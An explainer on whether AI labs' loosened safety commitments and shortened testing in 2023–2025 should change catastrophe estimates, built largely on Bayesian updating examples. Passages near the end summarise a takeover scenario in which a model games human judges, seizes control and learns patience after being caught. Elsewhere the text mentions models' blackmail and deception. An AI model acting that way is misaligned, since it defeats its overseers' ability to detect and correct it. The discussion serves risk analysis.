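# Whether AI lab conduct in 2023–2025 was new evidence of catastrophic risk or already expected

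## What is the disagreement about?

A few companies, called frontier labs, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Several of their leaders have warned for years that AI could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction, and the labs have published policies for preventing this. Between 2023 and 2025, the labs rewrote some of those policies, spent less time testing some models before release, and lost many of their safety staff.

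People who worry about AI catastrophe disagree about whether the labs' conduct in 2023–2025 was new evidence of risk. Some raised their estimate of the chance of disaster. Others left theirs unchanged, reasoning that anyone who had thought about it carefully had already assumed that competing companies would hurry. The two camps often agree about what the labs did, and even that it was wrong.

### What the labs are trying to do, and what they promised

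Alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. Developers train a modern model on a great deal of data and reward the outputs they like, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They then test the model, but they cannot know from the tests whether it will behave well in situations they never tried. A failure in one of today's chatbots is usually an embarrassment, but it might be permanent in a system able to deceive its overseers, copy itself and resist shutdown.

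Nobody knows how hard alignment is. For comparison, *How hard a problem is alignment?* includes a rough count of the labour that went into making steam engines safe, from the first ideas about steam power around 1700 to a reasonable safety record around 1900. The comparison is a loose guide at best, since engineers could study a burst boiler and build a better one. Technical pessimism is the belief that alignment is hard even for careful developers, and it has some support inside the labs. Axios (2026) reports in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

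A safety framework is a lab's published policy linking dangerous capabilities in a model to required safeguards. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. *The AI doomers are getting doomier* (2025) compares the escalating levels in these documents to DEFCON, the American military's alert scale. In outline, a lab names a worrying capability in advance, such as giving real help to someone who wants to build a biological weapon, and tests each new model for it. If a model has the capability, the lab puts the matching safeguards in place before going further, and stops if it can't.

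The commitment to stop mattered most to outsiders. Mowshowitz (2026) recalls in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many of them saw the frameworks as a compromise in which the labs could continue for now because they had agreed to a trigger for slowing down later. But the frameworks were voluntary. Each lab wrote its own, judged for itself whether a model had crossed a threshold, and could change the threshold.

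### Putting a number on catastrophe

A catastrophe estimate, usually called p(doom) in slang, is a person's stated probability that advanced AI causes human extinction or permanent loss of control. According to *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité* in L'Express, a Boston programmer seems to have first used the term p(doom) in 2009, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, later popularized it.

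By September 2026, people were discussing these numbers outside specialist forums. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the labs of "gambling with our lives", and his post drew over 110 million views, according to *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) called the term "suddenly mainstream".

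Estimates of catastrophic risk from AI vary widely. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, cites a December 2024 survey that asked researchers how likely extinction or extreme disempowerment is. The median answer was 10%. A quarter of the researchers said 1% or less, and another quarter said more than 25%, with some at 100%. Estimates vary partly because people count different outcomes. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, writing on its blog, gives about 35% for a takeover by misaligned AI but about 50% for anything going catastrophically wrong, which includes people using AI to seize power. Estimates also cover different periods, as Hubinger's covers ten years while many others have no time limit.

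A serious objection to giving such figures is that none of them comes from a validated model. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay reposted in 2026, says their main effect is to "launder vague intuitions and fears through a facade of quantification". Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023, partly agrees. In an interview that Harford quotes, he called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

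The objection weakens estimates of the risk more than arguments about whether those estimates should change. To decide whether an event should raise an estimate, one has to judge whether the event was more likely in a world heading for disaster than in one that was not. People get that judgement wrong, but it is a smaller one than producing an estimate from nothing.

An estimate of catastrophic risk has to combine a view of the technical problem with a view of the people working on it. A careless lab may get away with carelessness if alignment turns out to be easy, and a patient lab might still solve a hard problem given time. The worst case is a hard problem in the hands of developers who are in a hurry. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* (2026) bases its estimate on eleven claims, any one of which would be a reason not to expect doom. They include a technical claim, that "superalignment"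 (keeping control of systems far cleverer than people) is a tractable problem, and a claim mostly about companies, that "we have a safe AI development process". An earlier version of the calculation came to about 37.5%, which the author then lowered because it felt far too high.

Institutional pessimism is the belief that developers and governments will not take the care that the technical problem requires. Lab conduct, meaning what the labs do about testing, disclosure, staffing, release decisions and their own commitments, bears mainly on this half of a risk estimate. A shortened test may show how little time the labs will spend on alignment, but it does not make alignment harder.

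### Three readings of the same record

Some see the labs' conduct as new evidence because it weakened promises that had seemed worth something. In 2023 an outsider could not see how much a lab would give up for safety. The labs had said they would stop if the tests came back bad, and it was reasonable to give that some weight. On this view, each loosened commitment was a reason to give it less. *Have we already lost?* (2026) describes such a change of mind by a co-author of the original proposal for responsible scaling policies. Under that proposal, companies would halt development when they found dangerous capabilities. The co-author now thinks this is unlikely to work, partly because many of the policies that came after Anthropic's were less strict or less well specified. This change of mind supports the position better than a casual onlooker's would, because the co-author had worked on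 the plan and presumably understood the incentives.

People read the resignations in the same way. Fortune (2024) wrote that departures from OpenAI mattered because they might reveal how careful the company was and whether the pursuit of profit was leading it into danger. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

The opposing view is that a competent estimate had already assumed competitive, hurried labs. A company that pauses while its rivals continue could lose customers, investors, and perhaps its influence over the outcome, so one should expect it to break a promise to pause once keeping the promise would mean such losses. Similar doubts appeared in print early. *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023) compares a lab's thoughtful public statement to one from an oil company. An environmentalist reading the oil company's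 statement feels heard and admires the firm commitments, but then starts to wonder whether the company will simply go on being an oil company.

Yudkowsky has put the point most bluntly. In February 2026, just after the period in question, Anthropic cited competition in dropping its commitment not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Yudkowsky wrote that he would feel betrayed if he had ever had "the faintest, tiniest credence" in the policy, and asked others to stop being surprised in the same direction every time. A commenter under Mowshowitz's essay asked where Yudkowsky had written the prediction down beforehand, searched, and could not find it. Another remembered hearing him make such predictions, in company, in 2024.

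The disagreement depends largely on why the labs hurried. AI Impacts, a research group, distinguishes between incentives that really form a race and people merely racing, though the two look alike from outside. If the incentives would make any developer hurry, haste is weak evidence about the people in charge, and a forecaster who understood the incentives would have learned little from it. If the labs could have gone slower and chose not to, their haste is evidence about them. Someone could have foreseen the competitive pressure and still expected the labs to resist it more.

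Mowshowitz also points out, in terms both camps could accept, that an inevitable betrayal stings less but should lead people to expect another. A lab's broken promise is therefore a reason to doubt the promise that replaces it, even if nobody was surprised when the lab broke the first one.

Both positions treat the labs' record as bad and disagree about whether it was new evidence, but the record may also contain some good signs. By 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind had all set out graded precautions, and the labs had studied some of their own models' more alarming behaviour, including blackmail and deception, as *The AI doomers are getting doomier* notes. A pessimist who had expected none of this should have become a little less pessimistic, because counting lapses but not restraint would raise their estimate of the risk whatever the labs did. *My P(doom) is 17.42%* later described a similar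 shift. It found the reaction of labs and governments to the loss-of-control incidents of 2026 more encouraging than the outlook a year before, though it still held that developers would probably fail to catch a rogue superintelligence in time.

### Bad, predicted, informative

People arguing about the labs tend to confuse whether the conduct was bad, whether anyone predicted it, and whether it should change the estimated probability of catastrophe. They treat a yes to one of these questions as if it settled the others.

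In an invented case, a lab has promised to test every model for two months before release, but cuts the testing to a week when a rival announces a stronger model. Two forecasters, Ana and Ben, agree that this was bad behaviour. Both put the chance of catastrophe at 30% if labs in general hurry and 10% if they take care. But before this, Ana had thought it 90% likely that labs would hurry, so her overall estimate was 28% (nine tenths of 30, plus one tenth of 10). Ben had thought it only 20% likely, so his was 14%.

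Suppose this episode and others like it convince both of them that labs hurry, and both now put the risk at 30%. Ben has moved sixteen points and Ana two. Ana moved very little because her earlier estimate already took into account how likely labs were to hurry. She still has as much reason as Ben to be angry with the lab.

Suppose instead that the lab holds its model back for the full two months while the rival takes its customers, and that enough other labs do the same to convince both forecasters that labs take care. Both forecasts drop to 10%. Ana's falls eighteen points and Ben's four, so good conduct changes the pessimist's forecast more. Some bad conduct that nobody foresaw should change neither forecast. An ugly dispute over executive pay might be an example, if it was equally likely at careful and careless labs. Whether conduct was bad, whether it was expected, and whether it should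 change a forecast are therefore separate questions.

### Why it matters who is right

Suppose Ana had said she was 90% sure the labs would hurry, but had put the overall risk at 15%. By her own figures, it should have been 28%. When she sees the labs hurry and raises her estimate to 30%, most of the rise corrects her earlier mistake, although from outside it looks just like Ben's. Ben can keep watching the labs and adjusting, but Ana should check whether her estimate accounts for the other things she expects to happen. Otherwise, each of them will seem like new evidence when it happens.

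The answer also affects where people put their effort. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, describes how his fellow mathematician Jacob Tsimerman announced that year, straight after receiving a Fields Medal, that he was giving up mathematical research for AI safety. Tsimerman then set up an institute to bring mathematicians into the subject. He readily admits that an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more than better theory, especially in the short term, but he still wants the theory. If mathematicians lowered the probability of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, they would save over eight million lives in expectation.

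That reasoning depends on somebody using the theory. If a funder supported alignment research on the assumption that labs would apply the results, and the conduct of 2023–2025 surprised them, they have a reason to shift money towards laws, outside audits and treaties. A funder who already expected the conduct has no such reason, because their split between research and institutions should have reflected it from the start.

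Institutions also give some reason for pessimism. Axios reported that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in September 2026 that America could not pause because China would not. It also reported that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory third-party audits. OpenAI said it was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require, including a policy for reporting serious incidents.

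Low estimates can likewise assume good conduct. A reader of Hanania's article remarked that some optimistic forecasters surely assume governments will ban the technology or seriously curb it. If so, their low estimates are not an argument against regulation, because they are based on the expectation that it will happen.

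## When should an event that was expected change a probability?

In the invented case of Ana and Ben, a run of episodes convinced both forecasters completely, but real episodes seldom do that. A lab that shortens a test may be careless, or it may have found a quicker way of testing, so an outsider has to judge how strongly the episode points to carelessness. Bayes' rule turns that judgement into a new estimate. It also limits what people can consistently expect about their own future opinions, and anyone who says their earlier estimate already allowed for lab conduct is relying on that limit.

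### The theorem

Write H for a hypothesis and E for a piece of evidence that may or may not turn up. P(H) is the probability of H now, and P(H|E) is its probability once E has happened. Either E happens or it doesn't, so the probability of H splits into two parts:

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

The chance that two things are both true equals the chance of one of them, times the chance of the other given the first. Substituting that into each part gives:

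P(H) = P(H|E)P(E) + P(H|not E)P(not E)

Today's probability must equal the average of the two probabilities one might hold after learning whether the event happened, weighted by the chance of each outcome. Yudkowsky named this result in his essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, though statisticians already knew it as the law of total expectation.

In 1631, Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of people condemned as witches, described an argument in which every outcome supported the same conclusion. If the accused woman was afraid, her fear proved her guilt. If she was not afraid, that also proved her guilt, because witches were said to put on a bold face. Under probability theory, if fear makes guilt more likely, calm must make it less likely. A pessimist makes the same mistake by counting a lab's lapses as evidence of catastrophic risk but not counting its restraint as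 evidence against it.

### One shortened test and two forecasters

Let H be the claim that leading labs cut safety under pressure. Let E be the event that, in the coming year, a leading lab shortens its safety testing to keep up with a rival. E has a 90% chance of happening if H is true and still has a 30% chance if H is false, since even careful labs sometimes shorten a test. Catastrophe is 25% likely if H is true and 10% likely otherwise. The example also assumes that the shortened testing does no damage itself and matters only as evidence about the labs.

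Clara thinks H is 80% likely, so her catastrophe estimate is 22% (four fifths of 25%, plus one fifth of 10%). Dan thinks H is 30% likely, so his estimate is 14.5%.

The event is three times as probable if H is true (90%) as if H is false (30%). This likelihood ratio of 3 determines the size of the update, and the easiest way to apply it is to multiply the odds on H by 3. Clara's odds rise from 4:1 to 12:1, or about 92%, and Dan's rise from 3:7 to 9:7, or about 56%. If the year passes with no such cut, the likelihood ratio is 10% to 70%, or one seventh. Clara's odds then fall from 4:1 to 4:7, or about 36%, and Dan's fall from 3:7 to 3:49, or about 6%.

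| Forecaster | Probability of H at the start | Catastrophe estimate at the start | Estimate if a lab cuts its testing | Estimate if none does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 80% | 22% | 23.8% | 15.5% |
| Dan | 30% | 14.5% | 18.4% | 10.9% |

Clara had mostly expected the event, so her estimate rises by less than two points. It still rises because she had thought the cut 78% likely rather than certain. It would stay the same only if she were already sure about H, or if she thought careful and careless labs equally likely to shorten the test.

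People tend to forget the last column of the table. Clara's probability had a 78% chance of rising by about 1.8 points, so by the theorem it must have had a 22% chance of falling by about 6.5. If she says afterwards that she expected the cut, she must also accept that a year of full-length tests would have made her much less worried. If a pessimist can't imagine lowering their estimate in that case, the estimate didn't already account for the event, because it didn't depend on how the labs behaved.

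An event can change a probability even when it isn't very surprising. Dan had given the cut a 48% chance, and his estimate still rose by four points after it happened.

All of this depends on the ratio, which depends on what careful labs would do. *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* says that forming a ratio requires imagining oneself in a world where each hypothesis is true, including those one finds unlikely. Someone who distrusts the labs may struggle to picture how conscientious people would act under a deadline. Dan should end up at 15.9% if such people would shorten a test 60% of the time, and at 21.9% if they would do it 10% of the time. Much of the argument over lab conduct is probably a disagreement about how often careful labs would do such things.

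### A predictable direction

Clara is 78% confident that her estimate of catastrophic risk is about to go up. If she expects to be more worried next year, it seems she should be more worried now.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had written a long report on AI risk in 2021, answers this with an example about an election. Suppose you are 99% sure that Donald Trump has won, and you are about to check the result in the newspaper. You should be 99% sure that your confidence will rise to 100%. But you can't raise it in advance, because there is a 1% chance that it will drop to zero. Weighted by probability, the two outcomes average 99%, your starting point. So the direction of an update can be predictable, as long as the average change is zero.

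*Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* (Demski, 2019) gives the example of a universal law that someone already mostly believes. Each day without a counterexample adds a little confidence even though it was fully expected, while a single counterexample would destroy the belief.

A sensible forecast can be more likely to rise than to fall, but people often carry the misreading over to forecasters and suppose that their forecasts should wander up and down with no trend. Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, traces one version of this to a Facebook post in which Yudkowsky hoped for "a random epistemic walk like a sane person with self-respect". Lewis's counterexample is a forecaster who, in January 2022, gave Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election. A forecaster who thinks Macron is ahead should expect the next piece of news to favour him. Good news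 might raise the forecast to 63% and bad news lower it to 54%, which balances if good news is twice as likely as bad. The good news still raises the forecast when it arrives, because the forecaster had treated it only as likely, not as certain.

This somewhat weakens Yudkowsky's complaint that people keep being surprised in the same direction. If Clara is right about the labs, her probability should rise in a series of small steps. The complaint is stronger against people whose probabilities rise in large steps.

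*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) defines the uncertainty of a probability p as p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. It defines movement as the sum of the squared changes in the probability over time. For anyone who updates correctly, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, because people should change their minds only as much as they are learning.

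Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 20% has an uncertainty of 0.16, so they should expect a total movement of 0.16 between now and learning the answer. A twenty-point change contributes 0.04, so four of them reach that total. The equality holds only on average, so one history of large changes proves little, but a person who moves twenty points at every scandal and always moves back is probably overreacting. A one-point change contributes only 0.0001, so someone could make one every week for about thirty years before reaching the total. *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* likewise defends one-point changes in most weeks as consistent with rational behaviour, though it advises against consciously trying to make them.

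Forecasters tend to revise their probabilities too much. Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to more than three thousand people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found that the forecasts moved about 20% more than the forecasters' gains in certainty justified. Those questions had answers within a few years. Nobody has a comparable record for estimates of AI catastrophe, where forecasters get much less feedback.

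The theorem also applies only to what a person expects of their own estimates, so Clara can predict that Dan's will rise without violating it. She thinks a cut is 78% likely, so she expects his estimate to average 16.8% afterwards, while Dan, using his own figures, expects it to average 14.5%, where it is now. This distinction may best explain a remark by Yudkowsky that, after learning more about a subject, he realised almost any specific fact would have moved him the same way. *Understanding Eliezer's "Any Fact Would Move Me in the Same Direction"* examines the remark, which its author at first suspected of violating the theorem. But if somebody's estimate is badly off, a better-informed observer can expect most facts to push it one way, although the person holding the estimate can't expect that without changing it.

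However, other people moving towards a forecaster's view is only weak evidence that the forecaster was right. Lewis imagines ten questions on which the consensus is correctly 90%, and a forecaster who says 99% on all ten. On nine of them, the consensus moves towards the forecaster, who looks far-sighted. On the tenth, the forecaster is badly wrong, and the penalty is large enough to make their overall score worse than that of the consensus.

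### Harder cases for "priced in"

Most people who say they expected the labs' conduct mean that they expected something like it. Whether they expected a particular event depends on how they divided their probability among the specific events that would have fit that general expectation.

Suppose Clara's 80% is split equally between two cases. In the first, every leading lab cuts safety under pressure, and catastrophe is 30% likely. In the second, all but the most careful lab do, and catastrophe is 20% likely. Her overall estimate is still 22%. Now the most careful lab shortens its tests, which she had thought 90% likely in the first case and 30% likely otherwise. Her estimate rises to 25.6%, an increase about twice as large as the earlier one. She expected labs to cut corners, but she was unsure whether the most careful one would, and the shortened tests were evidence that it would.

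The opposite mistake is to think an event must be important because nobody predicted its details. Almost any event is improbable when described in enough detail. The chance that a particular lab would drop a particular test in the second week of May might have been 3% if labs cut safety and 1% if they don't. Both chances are small, but the likelihood ratio is still three, so the event should change the probability as much as a less specific event with the same ratio.

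The timing of an event can be informative even when the event itself was certain. Suppose a forecaster is sure that labs will eventually abandon a promise but doesn't know how soon. If labs give way easily, there is a 50% chance that it happens within a year. If they hold out, the chance is 10%. When a lab abandons its promise in the eighth month, the odds that labs give way easily rise fivefold. The forecaster's view of whether labs keep promises hasn't changed, but the forecaster should now expect to have less time to respond.

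The more confidently a theory predicts trouble, the more an uneventful period counts against it. In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Scott Alexander considers two theories about whether sending Ukraine new weapons might provoke Russia to use a nuclear one. One theory says each new type of weapon carries a 2% risk, and the other says it carries none. Someone who starts with even odds and sees three new weapons pass without incident should lower the probability of the 2% theory only to 48.5%. If the theory had predicted a 98% risk, one quiet episode would nearly have refuted it. By the same reasoning, several releases in which labs keep their word would refute the claim that they will certainly break it at any given release, but not the claim that they might.

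Suppose a lab abandons its testing instead of just shortening it, and Clara had put the chance of this at 10% if labs cut safety under pressure and 1% if they don't. The likelihood ratio is ten, and her estimate rises to 24.6%. Even more extreme conduct can't raise it above 25%, because that is her estimate for a world in which labs cut safety. If she ends up at 40%, she has also changed that figure, possibly with good reason. Perhaps she chose it with trimmed tests in mind, and a lab with no tests at all is much more dangerous. But in that case her earlier estimate hadn't accounted for what happened, even if she had expected labs to cut safety.

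People can also easily count the same evidence more than once. Say three labs shorten their tests in one month. If Dan treats the cuts as independent evidence, he multiplies his odds by the same likelihood ratio three times, and his estimate rises from 14.5% to 23.8%. But suppose all three labs were reacting to the same rival's release, and once one had shortened its tests, each of the others was 95% likely to follow if H is true and 90% likely if H is false. The second and third cuts then have likelihood ratios barely above one, so his estimate should rise only to about 18.8%.

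Events are redundant evidence when they are linked by something that would exist even if H were false, such as a shared rival, or three newspapers working from one leaked memo. The labs' shared disposition to hurry doesn't by itself make events redundant. If H is true, several labs will cut safety, and that is the pattern Dan is trying to detect.

The example has so far assumed that outsiders would always hear about a cut. Demski warns against this assumption, because failing to observe E is different from observing that E did not happen. Suppose that half of all cuts stay secret, whatever kind of lab makes them. A reported cut still moves Clara to 23.8%, but a year without reports now lowers her probability only to 20.8%, instead of 15.5%, because a lab may have made a cut and hidden it. A pessimist may therefore be right to take little comfort from a quiet year. But they need to say beforehand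 how much they think the labs can hide, or they could use secrecy to explain away any amount of good behaviour.

Demski also discusses evidence that somebody has selected to make a case. He once thought people should ignore such evidence, except for mathematical proofs, which count even though the person presenting them may never have looked for a refutation. He now thinks weaker evidence differs from proof only in degree, so it can count too. His better rule is to compare how convincing the case is with how convincing one would expect it to be given the selection, and to update on the difference. A determined critic could list ten lapses at almost any large company. If a list of a lab's lapses is about as bad as one would expect from such a critic, it should change our estimate of the risk very little, and a weaker list should make the lab look better. The same adjustment applies to a lab's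 own account of its safety work.

### Believing it and seeing it

Carlsmith's election example comes from *Predictable updating about AI risk*, an essay he published in May 2023. He had noticed that each time a company released an impressive new model, people who had not been worried about AI became worried. Some of them had learned something, but many had already expected AI to improve quickly, and he thought they should have been worried in advance.

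Carlsmith gives a limit that follows directly from the theorem. Nobody should assign more than a 1/x chance to their probability later rising x-fold. Suppose you are at 1% and think there is a 30% chance that you will later be at 10%. Even if you dropped to zero in every other case, your average future estimate would be 3%, so you should already be at 3% or more. If you are at 1%, the chance of ever reaching 10% can be at most one in ten. He applies the same limit to people who are nearly certain of doom. Someone at 99.99% should assign less than a 1% chance to ever falling to 99%.

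He worries mainly about what happens when an abstract expectation becomes concrete. He imagines someone who is 80% sure that GPT-6, then a hypothetical future model, will be "scary smart". Before the model arrives, this person says catastrophe would be 20% likely if it is scary smart and 10% likely otherwise, for an overall estimate of 18%. When the model arrives and is scary smart, the person feels that 50% is closer. If that was always going to be their considered view, their overall estimate should have been 42% from the start. Ana made the same kind of mistake when she was 90% sure that labs would hurry but put the overall risk at 15%.

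Carlsmith says he made this mistake himself. His 2021 report put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that the relevant kind of AI would exist by then at 65%. These figures implied that if such systems were built, he would be about 92% confident that humanity would avoid catastrophe. On reflection, he expected to be much more frightened than that. Soon afterwards he more than doubled his estimate of the risk, a change that his own rule required him to consider less than 50% likely. He allows that new evidence might explain part of the change, but he favors the explanation that he had simply been wrong.

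Carlsmith compares the experience to that of young men signing up for a war. Beforehand, they might say they expect the trenches to be horrible and some of their friends to die. They believe it, in a way, but the trenches still change them. Some of his own examples concern companies. People worried about AI had warned about racing for years, and in the months before he wrote the essay, Google went into a "Code Red" over AI and Microsoft's chief executive announced that the race was starting that day. Carlsmith says he became more worried at a gut level over those months, and suspects his feelings were catching up with what he already knew intellectually.

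Like Ana, some people who raised their estimates between 2023 and 2025 may have been correcting old figures. Carlsmith generally trusts his later self more, because his later self has more information, but he admits this is a judgement call. For example, a person with a fear of flying knows that their estimate of the chance of a crash will rise sharply once they are on the plane, but they shouldn't raise it now for that reason.

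Even so, some growing worry is legitimate. Carlsmith borrows an example from the AI researcher Katja Grace, about a boat on a river. There is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and if there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you. The risk of death is 8% now and will rise to 10% if no sign appears, which is the likely outcome. Similarly, someone who had thought it likely but uncertain that labs would hurry could expect to become somewhat more worried when they did. But in the example, the missing sign justifies a rise of only two points. A person who jumps to 50% has either learned something about the size of the waterfall or never believed their original figures.

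Carlsmith thinks people should abandon an old estimate and admit the error if the estimate was silly, rather than keep it for the sake of consistency. He also criticizes pessimists who let evidence raise their concern but not lower it. He recalls overhearing one say in 2018 that he would accept empirical arguments for concern but only a priori arguments for comfort.

### Dramatic events and faulty models

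Alexander (2024), in *Against Learning From Dramatic Events*, makes the broadest case for leaving a probability nearly unchanged after an expected event. His example is whether COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory. Suppose that before the pandemic you were undecided between two theories, one that lab leaks cause a pandemic in 33% of decades and the other that they do so in 10%, and your overall estimate was about 21%. If COVID turns out to be a lab leak, your estimate should rise to about 27.5%, and if not, it should fall to about 20%. He argues that anyone who would ban dangerous virus research at 27.5% should probably ban it at 20% too, so the origin of this one pandemic should hardly affect policy.

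He says the same about the attacks of 11 September 2001. Beforehand, a careful analyst could have looked at the record of smaller attacks, estimated that an enormous one would come perhaps once in fifty years, and set the security budget to match. When it came, the right response would have been to check the estimate and carry on. Instead, surprise led to an overreaction. He thinks effective altruism, a movement he belongs to, did something similar. After the fraud at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, its members resolved to call out suspicious chief executives early and to support strong boards. Then OpenAI's board tried and failed to remove its chief executive, and they seemed to draw the opposite lesson.

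*Against Recent Events* goes further, arguing that serious thinkers should draw on the whole of human history, because recent events look small beside it. Applied to lab conduct, that advice mostly favours the people who weren't surprised, because history has many examples of companies cutting corners under competition and few of companies giving up a lead to be careful.

Alexander accepts that dramatic events matter in another way. Many people in Hollywood already knew about sexual abuse there before the allegations against Harvey Weinstein. The allegations let everyone see that everyone else knew, so a campaign that had looked hopeless could succeed. A lab's broken promise might likewise help to get a law passed while hardly changing a well-informed forecaster's estimate of the risk.

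But his argument works best where the record is long. He is right that one more mass shooting adds little to a list of over a hundred. But there are only a handful of frontier labs, and by 2023 very few of their promises had come under serious pressure. Each new case counts for more when the record is that short. Even in his own lab-leak calculation, one event raises the estimate by more than a quarter.

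One of the exceptions he lists fits the labs fairly well. He says some events are less like draws from a distribution and more like finding out how the world works. If your spouse cheats on you at the first opportunity, you should change your opinion of them a great deal. An outsider who had taken the labs' commitments at face value could say that the labs did the same when those commitments first became hard to keep. Clara would answer that she had never trusted the labs to keep them.

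Another of his exceptions is an event that reveals a deeper flaw in one's model. The theorem doesn't help here, because it shows how to divide belief among the hypotheses one has, not whether any of them is true. *update more slowly* points out that updating like a good Bayesian means assuming the correct hypothesis is already on the list, and recommends taking time to think before accepting the first explanation that comes to mind. If Clara and Dan have both described the labs badly, neither should expect the theorem to correct the mistake.

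A rough check is to ask how likely one's hypotheses, taken together, had made the general kind of event that occurred. Clara's figures implied about an 8% chance that a lab would abandon its tests altogether. If one lab does, she may just have been unlucky. But her figures put the chance of three unconnected labs all doing so below one in a thousand. If that happens, she should suspect that neither of her descriptions of the labs was right, and reconsider the 25% as well as the 80%.

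## What had forecasters written about lab conduct before 2023?

Clara could check her view of the labs against events because she had put numbers on it beforehand. Few real forecasters did that, but between 2017 and 2022 several people who had thought hard about AI risk wrote down how they expected developers to behave, and one lab wrote down how it intended to behave. They disagreed more than you would expect from the later claim that careful forecasters had always assumed the labs would race.

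### Who expected a race?

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the late stages of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) could become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

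This promise is fairly specific for a company, since it names an action and roughly when OpenAI would take it. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was safety-conscious and how close the rival had come. In the same document, the company said it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. That committed it to staying near the front of the race it feared. It gave no probability that the race would happen or that it would keep its promise.

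OpenAI cited the clause again in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) as part of a structure meant to align its incentives with a good outcome. Euronews (2026) reported in April that the company would no longer step aside in this way.

Yudkowsky thought the race had begun before OpenAI published the Charter. In November 2017, he wrote in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had been trying to build a safe lead over everyone else, and that Elon Musk, who had helped found OpenAI, then started "an openness fad and an arms race".

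In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, recorded in August 2019, Shah, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, said it seemed somewhat untrue to him that competitive pressure would push people to build more powerful AI in spite of safety failures. He distinguished AI from nuclear weapons, a common comparison, because a country can gain from being able to destroy its enemies, whereas an AI catastrophe would kill the developers too. He also expected AI to improve gradually, so that a lead would shift the balance of power only a little and nobody would ever reach a point where they had won. Even if the United States and China believed that whoever got to AGI first would win everything, he thought the threat of extinction would make them significantly more careful.

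Shah rejected an extreme kind of racing, in which developers give no thought to safety. Labs can consider safety and still test less than they should, so hurried testing in 2023–2025 only partly contradicts him.

### Racing as an assumption

Some writers assumed there would be a race and worked out what would follow. *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), an essay by Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues that an AI takeover is more likely than not if three assumptions hold. The first is that companies can reach world-changing AI by training ever larger models on varied tasks with human feedback. The other two are about how companies behave. The "racing forward" assumption is that they keep training the most powerful models they can, without pausing before those models could defeat all of humanity. The "naive safety effort" assumption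 is that they work hard to make their models behave well from day to day but take only the most basic precautions against a takeover.

Cotra explains the argument through an invented company, Magma, which trains a model called Alex. Magma's staff reward Alex for being honest and helpful, penalize it for deceit, look for situations in which it misbehaves, and retrain it on similar ones. Eventually Alex passes every safety test they can devise. But human judges make systematic mistakes, so a model that understands its own training can get more reward by seeming well behaved than by behaving well. Magma then puts many copies of Alex to work on scientific research, and people quickly lose the ability to understand or control what the copies are doing. At that point, Alex can get more reward by seizing control than by pleasing the judges. If Magma catches an early attempt and penalizes it, Alex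 will probably learn to be more patient.

Cotra said she made the two assumptions about conduct to show what would happen if labs made no special effort to prevent a takeover, and not because she believed them. People could then discuss which efforts might help. Her "more likely than not" is therefore the risk if labs race, and we can't infer from it how likely she thought racing was. Ana and Ben agreed about the risk if labs hurry but had very different overall estimates, and two readers who accept Cotra's whole argument could differ in the same way. So her assumption doesn't prove that she, or anyone who agreed with her, had already included the chance of racing in an overall estimate of the risk.

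She did make a forecast about racing in the same essay, but gave no number. She had the impression that many AI safety researchers were hoping, or even planning, for labs to push ahead until they reached a danger zone and then pause. She was "substantially less optimistic", and expected that if enormously powerful AI was possible, somebody, perhaps an authoritarian government, would race for it, and everyone else would feel some pressure to get there first. She thought people might still coordinate to be more careful, but only after a lot of preparation. If companies did race, she feared that their safety efforts might in effect be naive as well.

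Her impression of her colleagues is useful evidence because she recorded it in July 2022, before later events could distort it. If she was right, many people working on AI safety knew that labs were competing and had taken their haste into account, but still expected them to stop in time.

### What would a lab do about a warning sign?

Haste is much more dangerous if a lab also ignores what its tests find. Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued about this with Carlsmith after reading Carlsmith's 2021 report. Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021) includes both his criticisms and Carlsmith's replies.

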